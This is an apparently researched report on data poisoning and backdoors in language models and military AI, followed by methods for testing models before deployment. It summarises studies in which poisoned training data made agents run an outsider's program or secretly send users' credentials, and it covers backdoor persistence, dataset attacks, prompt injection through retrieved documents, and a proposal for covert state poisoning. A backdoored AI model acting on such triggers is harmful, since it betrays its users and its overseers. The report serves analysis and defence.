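To poison even 0.1% of a language model's training data, an attacker would have to write an implausible amount of text, because these models learn from so much of it. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a fixed number of documents would be enough. The UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and the AI company Anthropic collaborated on the study.

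The researchers trained models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. Each model got about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per parameter, so the largest was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The researchers added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to this text, each linking a trigger phrase with gibberish. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double the usual amount of text, to separate the effect of clean data from that of model size. They trained three models for each combination, 72 in total.

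Researchers tested each model by having it continue 300 passages with and without the trigger and comparing the perplexity of the results. An increase of 50 already means noticeably garbled text. With 250 poisoned documents, the trigger raised perplexity by over 200 at every model size, and the models wrote normally without it. With 100 documents, the attack failed. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

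In a second set of experiments, the trigger instead made the model switch from English to German. Phrases resembling the trigger mostly did not have this effect, and standard benchmark scores hardly changed. The researchers got similar results when they poisoned only the fine-tuning data. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, it took 50 to 90 poisoned examples to make the switch to German work more than 80% of the time, whether the full set had 1,000 examples or 100,000.

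The figure of 250 comes from testing one behaviour with one way of training, and it may not hold for others. Changing the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the parameters, raised the number of poisoned examples needed for GPT-3.5 Turbo from 20 to 90. The largest model tested was also small by current commercial standards.

The study's most important limit is that it tested only a simple behaviour, producing gibberish, which a user would notice at once. It did not try to produce anything like a false statement about a ship's cargo, which would be far more useful to an enemy. In its account of the work, Anthropic calls producing gibberish a low-stakes behaviour and says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or for more complex behaviours, such as writing insecure code, which earlier researchers had found harder to implant.

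### Harder behaviours

Two papers from autumn 2026 give a partial answer. Both are about agents, which are language models that take actions such as running commands on a computer.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch and poisoned 0.1% of the text. They designed the poison to make an agent download and run an outsider's program when a trigger appeared. They then turned the models into agents using only clean data. Each agent got 32 attempts at every request, and the attack counted as successful if any attempt produced the malicious command. The attack's success rate against the largest model was 92.7% when the trigger was a file path containing a certain company's name, which can occur naturally, and 10.5% when it was a rare string that an attacker would have to plant.

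Counting the best of 32 attempts makes the attack look more effective than it usually is, though that may not matter to an attacker who needs to succeed only once. The poisoned models did about as well as unpoisoned ones on ordinary tasks, and they never produced the command on one standard set of requests without the trigger, so these tests did not reveal the poisoning.

In this experiment, a 0.1% share was about 500,000 documents. In a single training run with only 2,500, ten times the number in the gibberish study, the rare trigger worked on just 1.4% of requests. This suggests that harder behaviours need many more poisoned documents, but the comparison is rough because these agents also went through a lot of clean training after the poisoning.

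The other paper, *SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026), poisoned fine-tuning data to make an agent secretly send a user's login credentials to an outsider. Here the attacker trains and publishes the model, so they can easily obtain poisoned examples. In 161 training runs with a 4-billion-parameter model, the backdoor never took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, and it became common from about 1,000. Near that boundary, the outcome depended partly on chance. Four runs with the same data but different random starting points had success rates from 23% to 99.7%.

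### Whether the count or the share matters

Researchers can separate the effect of the number of poisoned images from the effect of their percentage only if they vary the amount of clean data. The CIFAR-10 experiment kept that amount fixed, so "50 images" and "0.1%" describe the same run. The many image papers that report a percentage may actually have measured the effect of the number.

In the language-model experiments that varied both the number and the proportion of poisoned examples, whether a backdoor formed depended on the number. Pallakonda and colleagues found that 750 poisoned examples could make up 49% of the data and still be too few. The gearbox example suggests why extra clean data gives so little protection. Poison meant to shift the model's general behaviour has to outweigh clean examples of the same kind, but a backdoor has to outweigh only the clean examples that contain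 the trigger. If the trigger is rare, there are hardly any of these, however large the archive grows.

The share of poisoned data also largely determines how much a language model deteriorates in general. It can affect whether a backdoor stays hidden too, because a model that misbehaves without its trigger is easier to catch. When poisoned examples did not outnumber clean ones in Pallakonda and colleagues' runs, 31 of the 36 backdoored models almost never misbehaved without the trigger. When poisoned examples were the majority, this was true of only seven of 27.

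A buyer is safer worrying about the number of bad records than their percentage. If a supplier says 99.9% of the data is clean, an archive of 50,000 records could still contain 50 bad ones, and an archive of 50 million could contain 50,000.

### Whether later training removes a backdoor

Armed forces usually modify commercial models before using them, but further training on clean data does not reliably remove backdoors. If it did, a poisoned model would be a much smaller problem.

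People usually cite *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 paper by Hubinger and colleagues, as evidence that backdoors can survive safety training. As Souly and colleagues summarise it, the researchers fine-tuned a model from Anthropic's Claude family to have two kinds of backdoor, which survived standard safety training, particularly in larger models. The paper was influential, but because the researchers inserted the backdoors deliberately by fine-tuning, it did not show that poisoned web text could produce equally durable ones.

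Later results are mixed. In the 250-document project, further fine-tuning reduced the German-switching backdoor almost to zero in one model, and to below 30% in GPT-3.5 Turbo with only about 100 examples. But the researchers knew what the backdoor did, and their examples taught the models to answer German questions in English. A developer who does not know what a backdoor does cannot train against it as directly.

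Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) tested that more realistic case in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*. They fine-tuned three programming models, each with a backdoor that worked 100% of the time, on clean programming tasks. The backdoor's success rate fell to 8%, 20% and 7% for models with 3, 7 and 30 billion parameters. Reinforcement learning, a later stage that rewards a model for completing tasks, then left the rates at 7%, 20% and 8%. With 100 test cases per model, the changes after reinforcement learning are too small to be meaningful, but fine-tuning clearly weakened the backdoor without removing it.

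Clean training seems to remove crude backdoors much better than carefully made ones. The survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that simple safety retraining can eliminate many backdoors, but that some have survived several rounds. In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, Cui, Han and colleagues (2025) likewise found that ordinary backdoors fade over repeated fine-tuning, but that one designed to last, the kind a competent enemy would presumably want, kept over 99% of its effect.

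It is unclear whether bigger models are safer. In the experiments by Hu and colleagues, the naturally occurring trigger still worked after clean training on 13.1% of requests in the smallest model, 51.9% in the middle one and 92.7% in the largest. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) found the opposite trend. Its poison had no trigger and made models prefer one answer over another. After fine-tuning, a model with 65 million parameters kept about 40% of that bias, and one with 1.3 billion kept under 15%. Training may affect a general preference differently from a rule tied to a rare trigger. All of these models are small, so neither trend is a good guide to the largest commercial ones.

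The developers of the invented gearbox model might retrain it from scratch every year on the whole archive. If the 50 poisoned records are still there, the new model can learn the same exception again.

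## How poisoned data could reach a military system

The saboteur in the gearbox example could already edit the squadron's archive. A real attacker would first need to gain access to the data, a step most poisoning experiments skip. How hard that is depends on who can write to the data at each stage between the open web and the deployed tool.

### Public datasets

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) shows two ways an outsider with little money could plant examples in the huge public datasets that many developers start from.

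The first, split-view poisoning, works on image datasets that are lists of web addresses with captions. Their maintainers don't distribute the pictures because of storage costs, privacy and copyright, so each developer downloads them separately. Some of the domains (registered website names) expire, and anyone can buy them. The new owner can put a different picture at the old address, and later downloads will include it under the original caption.

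Carlini and colleagues priced the expired domains in ten datasets. For $60 a year, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images. For $1,000, the share ranged from at least 0.02% to 0.79% and was generally higher for older datasets. Even a new dataset could be vulnerable. COYO-700M took nearly a year to compile, and on the day it came out, an attacker could have bought control of 0.1% of its images for under $1,000.

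The researchers bought six domains from each dataset and logged the requests to see whether anyone still downloaded the images. They sent back an error message instead of a picture. Over six months they counted more than 800 downloads that a real attacker could have poisoned. They also simulated an attack on their own copy of LAION-400M by replacing 1,000 images, about one in 400,000. A model trained on that copy misclassified a chosen image as intended 60% of the time.

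The second method, frontrunning, exploits Wikipedia's snapshots. Developers usually train on these periodic copies of the whole encyclopedia, not on the live site. Volunteers remove most vandalism quickly, but a snapshot preserves whatever text is in an article when it is copied. The copying program worked through the articles in a fixed order, so the researchers could predict when it would reach a given article, usually to within about half an hour. About a third of corrections took more than an hour. From these figures, they estimated that an attacker could have got bad edits into the snapshot for 6.5% of English articles. Among the other languages they studied, the median was 8.2%. They made no edits themselves, and they concede that Wikipedia's bans and limits on rapid editing would keep a real attacker's success rate well below these estimates.

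Those prices and procedures date from 2022 and 2023. After the researchers warned the maintainers, six of the datasets began to include a cryptographic hash for each image. A hash is a short code computed from a file. It changes if the file changes, so developers can use it to detect a swapped image. The researchers also added a hash check to the most popular download program.

A developer who uses only images that match their original hashes may lose most of those still online. Of the 3.3 million images in one 2018 dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched, since websites also change pictures for harmless reasons such as resizing. Three datasets that appeared after the first version of the paper had no hashes. Wikimedia acknowledged the weakness in its snapshots, but the paper does not report any change to them. A hash also cannot help if the page was already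 poisoned when the maintainer first collected it. General crawls of the web, which supply much of the text for language models, have no trusted original to compare with.

### Contractors, downloaded models and GenAI.mil

People usually have to label specialised military data, and they may work for a contractor. Someone who buys an expired domain can change the images it hosts but not their captions. A labeller controls the labels instead and could, for example, label one type of launcher as a truck in every image. A supervisor who noticed might reasonably think the labeller had misunderstood the instructions.

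Developers who start from a downloaded model depend on whoever trained it, and almost anyone can publish a model on a model-sharing site. Pallakonda and colleagues assumed an attacker who publishes such a model when they trained an agent to send out login credentials.

Commercial language models reach US military staff mainly through GenAI.mil. The platform opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini and added versions of ChatGPT and Grok on 31 August 2026, according to *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026). These models learn partly from public text, so anyone whose web pages the companies collect can contribute to the training data, although the companies filter it. Company staff, and contractors who write or rate fine-tuning examples, can influence a model more directly.

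The Pentagon's published safeguards mostly protect its own data from leaks. All three models have cleared Impact Level 5, a standard for cloud services that handle sensitive unclassified information. OpenAI says data on the platform stays inside the government environment and does not train its public models, according to Military Times' *The military’s ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon’s GenAI platform* (2026). Neither measure affects what a model learned before it was added to the platform. A former defence official said preparing a model for the platform also requires security testing involving two defence agencies, but the article does not say whether the testers look for backdoors.

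Officials don't intend to use the models on GenAI.mil for combat, but staff do use them for planning. Nine writers in an Army corps used the platform to write a complete operations order for an exercise in six weeks, a job that normally takes a much larger staff six to nine months. MeriTalk's *DOD Rolls Out Secure Commercial AI Capabilities on GenAI.Mil* reports that the Pentagon suggested supply-chain management as a use when it announced Grok. The department also plans to offer the platform at higher classification levels, according to Edwards (2026) in *Cameron Stanley*.

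*Mind the Gap* (2024) argues that armed forces should insulate their AI from commercial models trained on public data. That would close this route, but the armed forces would lose the broad abilities that made them want the models.

The Pentagon designated one AI company, Anthropic, a "supply-chain risk" in 2026. The dispute was about limits the company wanted on the use of its models for mass surveillance and lethal autonomous weapons, rather than the tampering that the term suggests. Vincent reports that a federal judge ruled in August that the designation was illegal.

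### Data from the field

Once a system is in service, its operators collect new data, and developers may retrain the system on that data. Project Maven's vendors did this with pictures of Russian tanks, and an opinion article on Fox News says that developers also retrained targeting models on battlefield data.

An enemy can influence a military system's training data because it controls part of what the sensors record. For example, it could paint the same mark on hundreds of ordinary trucks and park them in the open. If analysts correctly label the images as trucks and developers train on them, the next version of the model may learn to associate the mark with trucks. The enemy could then paint the mark on missile launchers so that the model misidentifies them as trucks. This differs from camouflage because the marked trucks are meant to change a future model, not to fool the current one.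 The plan may fail because the enemy has to guess which images the developers will keep.

### Documents that a model searches

Many language-model tools search a collection of documents for passages that seem relevant to the user's question, then give the model both the question and the passages to write an answer. Anyone who can add a document to the collection can therefore influence the answer, but this is not data poisoning, because the model stays the same.

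A false document can mislead the tool within minutes of arriving, but only when the tool retrieves it to answer a question. Deleting the document ends the effect, and a careful reader can find it if the tool lists its sources. A falsehood in the model's parameters is harder to remove because there is no document to delete, and the developers may have to retrain the model.

Writers often treat poisoned training data and malicious instructions hidden in retrieved material as the same thing. An ExecutiveGov article on data poisoning, for example, includes an experiment in which hidden instructions in retrieved material made ChatGPT leak personal data from a Google Drive account. Screening the training data would not have stopped that attack.

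Users of GenAI.mil can add files to the platform, and by July 2026 they had built more than 100,000 custom agents. If an agent answers from a shared folder, anyone who can edit the folder can change the agent's source material. An outsider might also get misleading material into the folder, for example by sending a brochure to someone who files it there.

### The Pravda network

The best-known suspected attempt to influence chatbots through the web is the Pravda network, a group of websites that republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin commentators. NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, counted 150 domains aimed at 49 countries. Its report, which the AI Incident Database reproduces, cites an estimate of 3.6 million articles in 2024 from the American Sunlight Project, a group that studies disinformation. In February 2025, the American Sunlight Project warned that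 the network seemed to be trying to influence chatbots more than human readers, which it calls "LLM grooming", according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*, the group's researchers wrote only of a "potential intent".

In March 2025 NewsGuard tested ten leading chatbots on false claims from the network and reported that they repeated the claims in 33% of their answers. The models may have learned the claims from the network's articles during training. CEPA's *How to Make AI Tell the Truth* offers a version of this explanation, saying that training "treats frequency as credibility". Alternatively, the chatbots may have retrieved the network's pages when they searched the web for answers.

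News coverage confused training data with retrieved data. Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025) quotes a NewsGuard passage that is about "retrieved data", despite the headline. McKenzie Sadeghi, who co-wrote the NewsGuard audit, now defines grooming as publishing content so that it becomes part of what AI systems "retrieve and synthesize".

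Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, doubt that manipulation explains much of the result. They blame data voids, which are topics so poorly covered by reliable sources that unreliable ones dominate the search results. In April 2025 they put 13 questions about Kremlin claims to ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Copilot and Grok-2. They asked each chatbot every question four times in Manchester and four times in Bern, which gave 416 answers.

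Only 21 answers, or 5%, supported a false claim. The chatbots cited the network's sites in 34 answers (8%), nearly all from Copilot. Four of the 34 used the links to support a falsehood. Most of the others treated the claims as doubtful, but about a third of those presented the sites as one side of "conflicting reports". The citations came in response to narrow questions that closely matched the network's stories, such as those about detailed claims concerning biological laboratories. The researchers argue that successful grooming would also have produced citations on broad topics.

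They also criticise NewsGuard for not publishing all its questions, for using obscure questions designed to get around safety filters, and for counting answers that flagged a claim as disinformation together with answers that repeated it. These differences could explain much of the gap between 33% and 5%. But the 5% figure rests on only 13 questions, the researchers call their work preliminary, and all four chatbots are now old.

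Their argument is stronger against the training explanation than against deliberate manipulation. If training on the articles had changed the models' answers, the effect should not disappear as soon as a question becomes general. A shortage of other sources explains why the chatbots find the pages, but a propagandist who understood data voids would write about obscure subjects on purpose. Maristany de las Casas (2025), in *Talking points*, cites earlier research suggesting that hostile states may be doing this.

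Neither audit could inspect the companies' training data. A better test of whether models absorbed Pravda content in training would be to turn off web search and ask the same questions of models trained before and after the network grew. Researchers have implanted preferences in small models through poisoned web text, so poisoning through training is possible in principle, but the evidence on Pravda points mostly to retrieval.

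Alyukov and colleagues say ordinary users are unlikely to encounter such content, because it takes a very specific question on a poorly covered topic. Intelligence analysts routinely ask such questions, for example about the cargo of a particular ship, which few reliable websites discuss.

### Why states are interested

In *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (2025), an essay on the Lieber Institute's online forum Articles of War, US Army lawyer Major Aaron Conti proposes that the United States secretly corrupt the training data of Chinese and Russian military AI, in peacetime if necessary. This might make an enemy drone more likely to misidentify American vehicles. The legal basis would be the US law on covert action, which requires a presidential finding and notice to Congress. Conti thinks that even the suspicion of poisoning could help, because commanders who distrust their software may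 go back to slower human methods.

He calls poisoning cheap, but the $60 that buys 40,000 web pictures would not get anyone into a Chinese military laboratory. He says the surest method is to recruit an engineer on the other side, which he admits is also the hardest and riskiest.

Conti warns that opponents can do the same to the United States, which he considers especially vulnerable because it relies on open-source, commercial and foreign-derived datasets. In one of his examples, a logistics program learns to give critical supplies a low priority. Defense One (2025) describes Chinese companies that sell software to protect models from poisoned data and to generate inputs that fool models. These tools could also help an attacker practise, though they are evidence of a capability and not of an actual campaign. The British foreign ministry commissioned RAND's *Adversarial artificial intelligence*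 (2026), a study of how attacks on military AI could affect stability between states.

In *The Data Is the Target* (2026), originally published by Lawfare, Sam Bresnick and Emelia Probasco warn that a state using poisoned data only to fool an enemy's targeting system could also cause economic losses, civilian harm or escalation. In a passage reproduced by Homeland Security News Wire, they explain that armed forces combine their own intelligence with commercial and public data because decision-support systems generally work better with more data. They use the Chinese ship as an example, but there is no sign of poisoning in that case, so it mainly shows how mixing sources can go wrong without an attack.

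Samuel White, a legal scholar in Singapore, writes in *Poisoned Wells Before The War* (Articles of War, 2026) that civilian and military developers share and reuse datasets, so poisoned data can spread to medical or humanitarian systems and may be impossible to remove completely. He adds that international humanitarian law applies once an armed conflict exists, but poisoning happens mainly in peacetime, so the law often barely covers it at the time.

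Conti proposes limiting the risk to civilians by targeting a narrow set of military systems and designing triggers that work only in clearly military situations. That might be feasible with a closed military archive. It is much less convincing for public data, because the attacker can't control who downloads it, and the attacker's own country might download it too.

### Whether anyone has poisoned a military system

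None of these works identifies a military system in service that an enemy has poisoned. Conti's cases are hypothetical, and White writes that poisoning "will continue to occur" but names no instance. An opinion article in Breaking Defense (2026) says it is unclear whether the Pentagon has encountered the problem in its own systems. The article also says that the UK AI Security Institute has published evidence of hostile content in the training data of widely used models. The institute's 250-document study, at least, was an experiment, not a search for real attacks.

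Carlini and colleagues looked for a real attack on public data by searching two datasets for domains that had changed hands and now served different pictures. The only suspicious domain belonged to a speculator who was showing advertisements. They could not rule out other kinds of attack, and their search is several years old.

Silence about military cases is weak evidence either way. An attacker would hide the operation, the victim would probably classify it, and a backdoor may produce no symptoms until somebody uses the trigger. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that an attack has happened, and only a 10% chance that the public would have heard of it by now if it had. (Both figures are invented.) After hearing nothing, the reader should lower the estimate only slightly:

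0.20 × 0.90 ÷ (0.20 × 0.90 + 0.80) ≈ 18%.

The same calculation gives no reason to raise the estimate, because secrecy could hide an attack without making it more likely that one had occurred.

Closed networks give some protection. An outsider can't edit the files directly, and a backdoor that tries to send passwords to an outside computer will fail without a connection. The attacker also gets no feedback, so they can't easily tell whether the poison survived filtering and retraining. But disconnecting a model does not remove what it has learned, and a trigger can still arrive in a photograph or a report. The Western Journal's *More Dangerous Than Nuclear Weapons* quotes the head of a company that sells locally run military models as an alternative to internet-connected ones. Running a model locally keeps live web pages out of its answers, but the model may still have a backdoor if its developers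 started from a poisoned one.

An enemy may have easier options than poisoning data, such as stealing a password, jamming a radio link or covering a tank with netting. Atlantic Council's *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare* finds that military AI creates no fundamentally new kind of vulnerability compared with existing cyber risks, although the consequences could be greater. This is a good reason not to treat poisoning as the most likely cause of every strange output. But ordinary cyber defences could still miss poisoned data, because they mainly look for intruders and malicious programs, and a poisoned maintenance record can come from an authorised user in the correct format.

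### A maintenance archive and a web-trained model

The invented gearbox model and a commercial language model are exposed to different people.

| | Invented gearbox archive | Web-trained language model |
|---|---|---|
| Who can add training data | Mechanics, clerks, contractors, anyone who steals a login | Anyone whose pages the company collects, plus its staff and contractors |
| Share made up by 250 bad records | 0.5% of 50,000 | A tiny fraction of 1% |
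| How a trigger gets in | Someone must alter a gearbox or its readings | Someone must get text in front of the model |
| Who might notice odd behaviour | One squadron's mechanics | Millions of users |
| Tracing a bad record | Possible if the database logs every edit | Often impossible |

The language model is much easier for an outsider to reach, and the vast amount of clean text in its training data does little to protect it against a backdoor. But its developers filter the data in ways the attacker can't see, and many other people are competing to influence the same model.

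A closed military archive excludes outsiders, but many people and systems can still add data to it. Military records often depend on manual entry at many sites, and a squadron that buys its sensors from a contractor may also let the contractor's software write to the database. An insider can also target something as specific as one production batch, and may know how the developers will use the data. Because the system has so few users, someone is less likely to discover the effects of the poisoning by chance.

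Armed forces may soon use models trained on public web data to process their own records. According to Military Times, an OpenAI official suggested that the military could use ChatGPT to reconcile supply and maintenance information. If a squadron's mechanics used such a model to read gearbox records, a fault could come from either the records or the model's training data.

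## Testing the data and the system before deployment

A squadron can find many faults in the hypothetical gearbox model before any crew depends on it. Testers can check for poor data selection by comparing the training records with the conditions in which the model will be used. They can check for brittleness by running the model in conditions missing from its training data. A well-made backdoor could go undetected in both tests, so they also need separate checks for poisoning.

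### Deciding what the model has to do

The testers first write down how the squadron will use the model, including which climates the helicopters will fly in, how many hours a month they will fly, which sensors they carry, and whether mechanics will still inspect gearboxes that the model passes. A label such as "predictive maintenance" is too vague to show which records the testers need. The AI Now Institute, a research group that strongly criticises military AI, writes that such systems "cannot be effectively evaluated in the abstract". The institute also sees a case for a moratorium on military AI until better evidence exists, but one can accept its point about testing without supporting a moratorium.

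The testers also need a pass mark before they see any results. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, an AI Now paper, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) argue that nobody can judge whether a system is safe enough until somebody has set an acceptable level of risk. They want elected representatives and regulators to set it, not AI companies. As a precedent, they cite the nuclear engineer Chauncey Starr, who proposed an upper limit for nuclear power of about 100 deaths a year per million people, similar to the risks people accept in daily life. For the invented gearbox model, the pass mark might be catching at least 90% of the faults in every climate where the squadron flies.

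Khlaaf and Myers West reject using the average human as the standard because AI systems fail in different and less predictable ways than people do. That is a good reason to doubt a claim that a chatbot is "as good as an analyst". But the squadron has to choose between the model and its present inspections, so it needs to know which misses more faults. It could require the model to meet the fixed limit and to do better than the present inspections.

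### Comparing the data with the intended use

Testers can start by counting the records, and separately the faults, for each condition on their list. Counts for single conditions can still mislead. Suppose the invented archive contains five kinds of record and no others:

| Climate | Flying | Sensor |
|---|---|---|
| Temperate | Routine | Old |
| Temperate | Routine | New |
| Temperate | Intensive | Old |
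| Desert | Routine | Old |
| Arctic | Routine | Old |

The table includes every climate, both rates of flying and both sensors. But no record combines any two of the three conditions facing a squadron that is about to fly intensively in the desert with new sensors.

*Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) gives two measures that would reveal this gap. The first is the share of all valid combinations of t conditions that appear in the data:

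coverage = combinations of t conditions in the data ÷ all valid combinations of t conditions

With t = 2, the invented example has 16 possible pairs (six of climate and flying, six of climate and sensor, four of flying and sensor). The archive contains 11 of them, so its coverage is 69%. The second measure compares the training data with the data from testing or use:

missing share = combinations in use but not in training ÷ combinations in use

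A result of 0 means the training data contains every combination the model will meet, and 1 means it contains none. For the desert deployment, the result is 3 ÷ 3 = 1.

Software testers often check pairs of factors because, according to *Active Learning with Combinatorial Coverage* (2023), most software failures come from an interaction between only a few factors. This is less certain for trained models, and *Metric Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics* (2023) notes that the usefulness of combinatorial coverage measures depends heavily on the dataset. A missing pair can matter a great deal, as when Shaya's radar network identified only 9% of the vehicles whose types it had not seen at the steeper angle. The measures also count a pair as covered if a single record contains it, so testers should set a minimum number of records for each pair.

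Testers can then check the dates of the records. They can mark on a timeline when the fleet changed its bearings, sensors or maintenance rules, and count how many records come from before each change. They can also train a copy of the model on records up to a certain year and test it on records from each following year. If the detection rate drops from 90% to 84% in the first year, the squadron knows roughly how soon the model will need new data.

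To check the labels, experienced mechanics examine a sample of old inspection reports and label each gearbox again without seeing the original label. Testers should sample each label separately, because a random sample of all the records can hide a high error rate within one label. In the earlier example, clerks mislabelled 1% of the healthy gearboxes as faulty. A random sample of 300 records would contain about three of these errors, while a sample of 100 records labelled "faulty" would contain about 50.

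They should also allow for agreement by chance. Two mechanics who each call 99% of gearboxes healthy would agree about 98% of the time even if they chose the gearboxes at random. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

If the two mechanics agree on 99% of the records, κ is only about 0.5, where 1 is perfect agreement. Relabelling cannot help if the squadron scrapped a gearbox without opening it, because no evidence of its condition survives.

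The last comparison is between the training data and the test data. FitzGerald, Lazaridis and colleagues (2025) describe in *EdgeRunner 20B* how their company checked a language model it had trained on military documents. They searched the training data for exact and then close matches to the test questions and answers, and removed the few they found. A search like this finds copied text but would not show that two different sets of readings came from the same gearbox, so testers have to compare serial numbers as well.

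### What a datasheet records

These checks go faster if the dataset comes with a datasheet, a document modelled on the specification sheets for electronic components. The makers explain why, where and when they collected the data, and with what equipment. They also state who labelled the records and under what instructions, which records they deleted, and which uses they advise against. The makers of the invented archive might note that all the records came from depots that opened the gearbox, and a careful reader could then infer that gearboxes scrapped in the field are missing.

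A datasheet contains only what its authors knew and chose to write down. The makers of the MSTAR radar images could have described the sensor, the angles and the grassland accurately without realising that each vehicle type had its own background. A careless or dishonest datasheet also looks much like a good one. Testers should therefore treat a datasheet's contents as claims and check some of them, for example by comparing the listed dates and sites with a sample of records. The AI Now Institute complains that companies have become more secretive about their training data, so buyers of commercial models may have little to check.

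### Testing the model in new conditions

After checking the data, testers measure how the model performs on records that its developers did not collect. Ideally, a different team gathers these records at different bases after the developers have finished adjusting the model, because records from a single collection may all share a shortcut, such as the backgrounds in MSTAR.

The testers should report the result for each condition, because a model with an overall detection rate of 90% can have a rate of only 52% in the desert. But the more conditions they test, the more likely a good model is to fail one by chance. With 20 conditions and a 5% chance of failing each, it will fail at least one 64% of the time. A single failure should therefore lead to a second test with new data. The testers must decide in advance how many repeats to allow, since a bad model will also pass eventually if they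 keep retesting it.

Testers can simulate worn or broken sensors by altering real records. For the gearbox model, they might add noise to the vibration signal, shift the oil temperature by a few degrees, or delete one measurement entirely. These changes don't affect whether the gearbox was faulty or healthy, so the labels remain correct. It is best to increase the simulated damage in steps until the detection rate drops below 90%, so that mechanics can compare the damage at that point with the condition of their own sensors.

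The developers can estimate performance at a new location by training the model on all the bases except one, testing it on the base they left out, and repeating this for each base. With ten bases, this produces ten scores, and the lowest indicates how badly the model might do at an eleventh. This estimate is rough because the home bases may have more in common with one another than with a wartime airfield.

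Rare events are the hardest to test, since a well-maintained fleet produces few of them. Engineers can fit damaged gears to a gearbox on a test stand and record what the sensors show. This could provide data on dozens of faults in weeks, but a gear with a notch cut in a workshop may not vibrate like one with a crack that grew in flight. Testers should compare these artificial faults with whatever natural ones they have.

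### Whether the model can decline to answer

If a model gives probabilities, they should be accurate. Testers can measure the model's calibration error, but they need to measure it separately for each condition, because a model could be well calibrated on average across the whole fleet but badly overconfident in the desert.

A model is safer if it can decline to answer when its confidence is low, so that a mechanic decides instead. Suppose the invented model screens 5,000 desert gearboxes, of which 50 are faulty. It passes about 4,700, including 24 of the faulty ones. Its developers then let it answer "uncertain", and it does so for 620 of the gearboxes it had passed. Mechanics open those 620 and find 20 of the 24 missed faults. If they had opened 620 of the 4,700 at random, they would have found about three of the faults.

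This comparison with random selection shows whether the model's uncertainty is useful. Testers should always report how often the model declines to answer along with how often its answers are wrong, because a model that outputs "uncertain" every time would make no mistakes but the mechanics would have to open every gearbox.

### How many trials are enough

A short run of successes is weak evidence that failures are rare. Let p be the true failure rate and n the number of independent trials. The chance of no failures at all is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p for which such a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

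(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3 ÷ n.

After 100 trials without a failure, the true failure rate could therefore still be as high as about 3%. To show that it is below 1%, the testers need 299 trials, all without a failure (ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1, rounded up).

The squadron wants to know whether the gearbox model catches at least 90% of desert faults. To show this with 95% confidence, testers need to see the model catch 29 desert faults in a row (ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.90 ≈ 28.4). Faults occur in 1% of records, and 5% of records come from deserts, so only one record in 2,000 is a desert fault. The testers would need about 29 × 2,000 = 58,000 records, which this fleet would take nearly six years to produce. Collecting only desert records would reduce the number to 2,900, but the fleet produces just 500 of those a year, so the wait would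 be the same unless other forces could contribute records.

A test that allows no misses is also hard for good models to pass. The testers can allow a few misses if they collect more faults. The table shows how many faults they need for the same 95% confidence, and how often a model that really catches 95% of desert faults would pass.

| Misses allowed | Desert faults needed | Records needed | Chance that the 95% model passes |
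|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 58,000 | 23% |
| 1 | 46 | 92,000 | 32% |
| 2 | 61 | 122,000 | 41% |

Discovering that a model is bad takes much less time. The invented model catches only 52% of desert faults, so there is a 96% chance that it would miss at least one of the five available in the first year. A squadron that cannot wait six years can still learn from a small test, but it should not describe a result with no misses as proof of 90% detection.

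Testing many versions of the model can also invalidate the calculation. A version that catches exactly 90% of desert faults has a 4.7% chance of catching 29 in a row. If the developers submit ten such versions, each tested on 29 new faults, the chance that at least one passes is about 38%. If they instead adjust the model after every failure and retest it on the same 29 faults, the result soon stops measuring how well the model catches new faults.

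Browne and Bailey accept that testing an AI system may take thousands of simulated flights or test cases and delay its deployment. They consider the delay worthwhile because a failure in combat could do so much harm. The argument is strongest for a system that replaces an existing safeguard. If mechanics keep doing their normal inspections and use a model only to find extra faults, their squadron can start using it with less evidence and collect the rest during use.

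### Why language models need different tests

The gearbox model gives one of two answers, and a mechanic can open the gearbox to see which was right. A language model can summarise ten intelligence reports in many acceptable ways, and a summary can be mostly right but contain one dangerous mistake. Somebody has to grade it, and graders disagree. In *GeopoliticalQA* (Solopova, Havlytskyi and colleagues, 2026), three analysts rated questions and answers about geopolitical reports on a scale from 1 to 3. All three gave the same score 63% of the time, but the average κ, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.24, partly because most scores were 3 and one analyst was stricter than the others.

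Human grading is slow, so researchers often use a second language model as the judge. Solopova and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 matched individual analysts' scores between 63% and 80% of the time, roughly as often as the analysts matched one another. A judge seems to do better with precise instructions. In *WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), language models judged whether military plans were lawful. They agreed with human experts 89% of the time with a checklist written by military lawyers and 71% without it, though the comparison covered only 27 scenarios.

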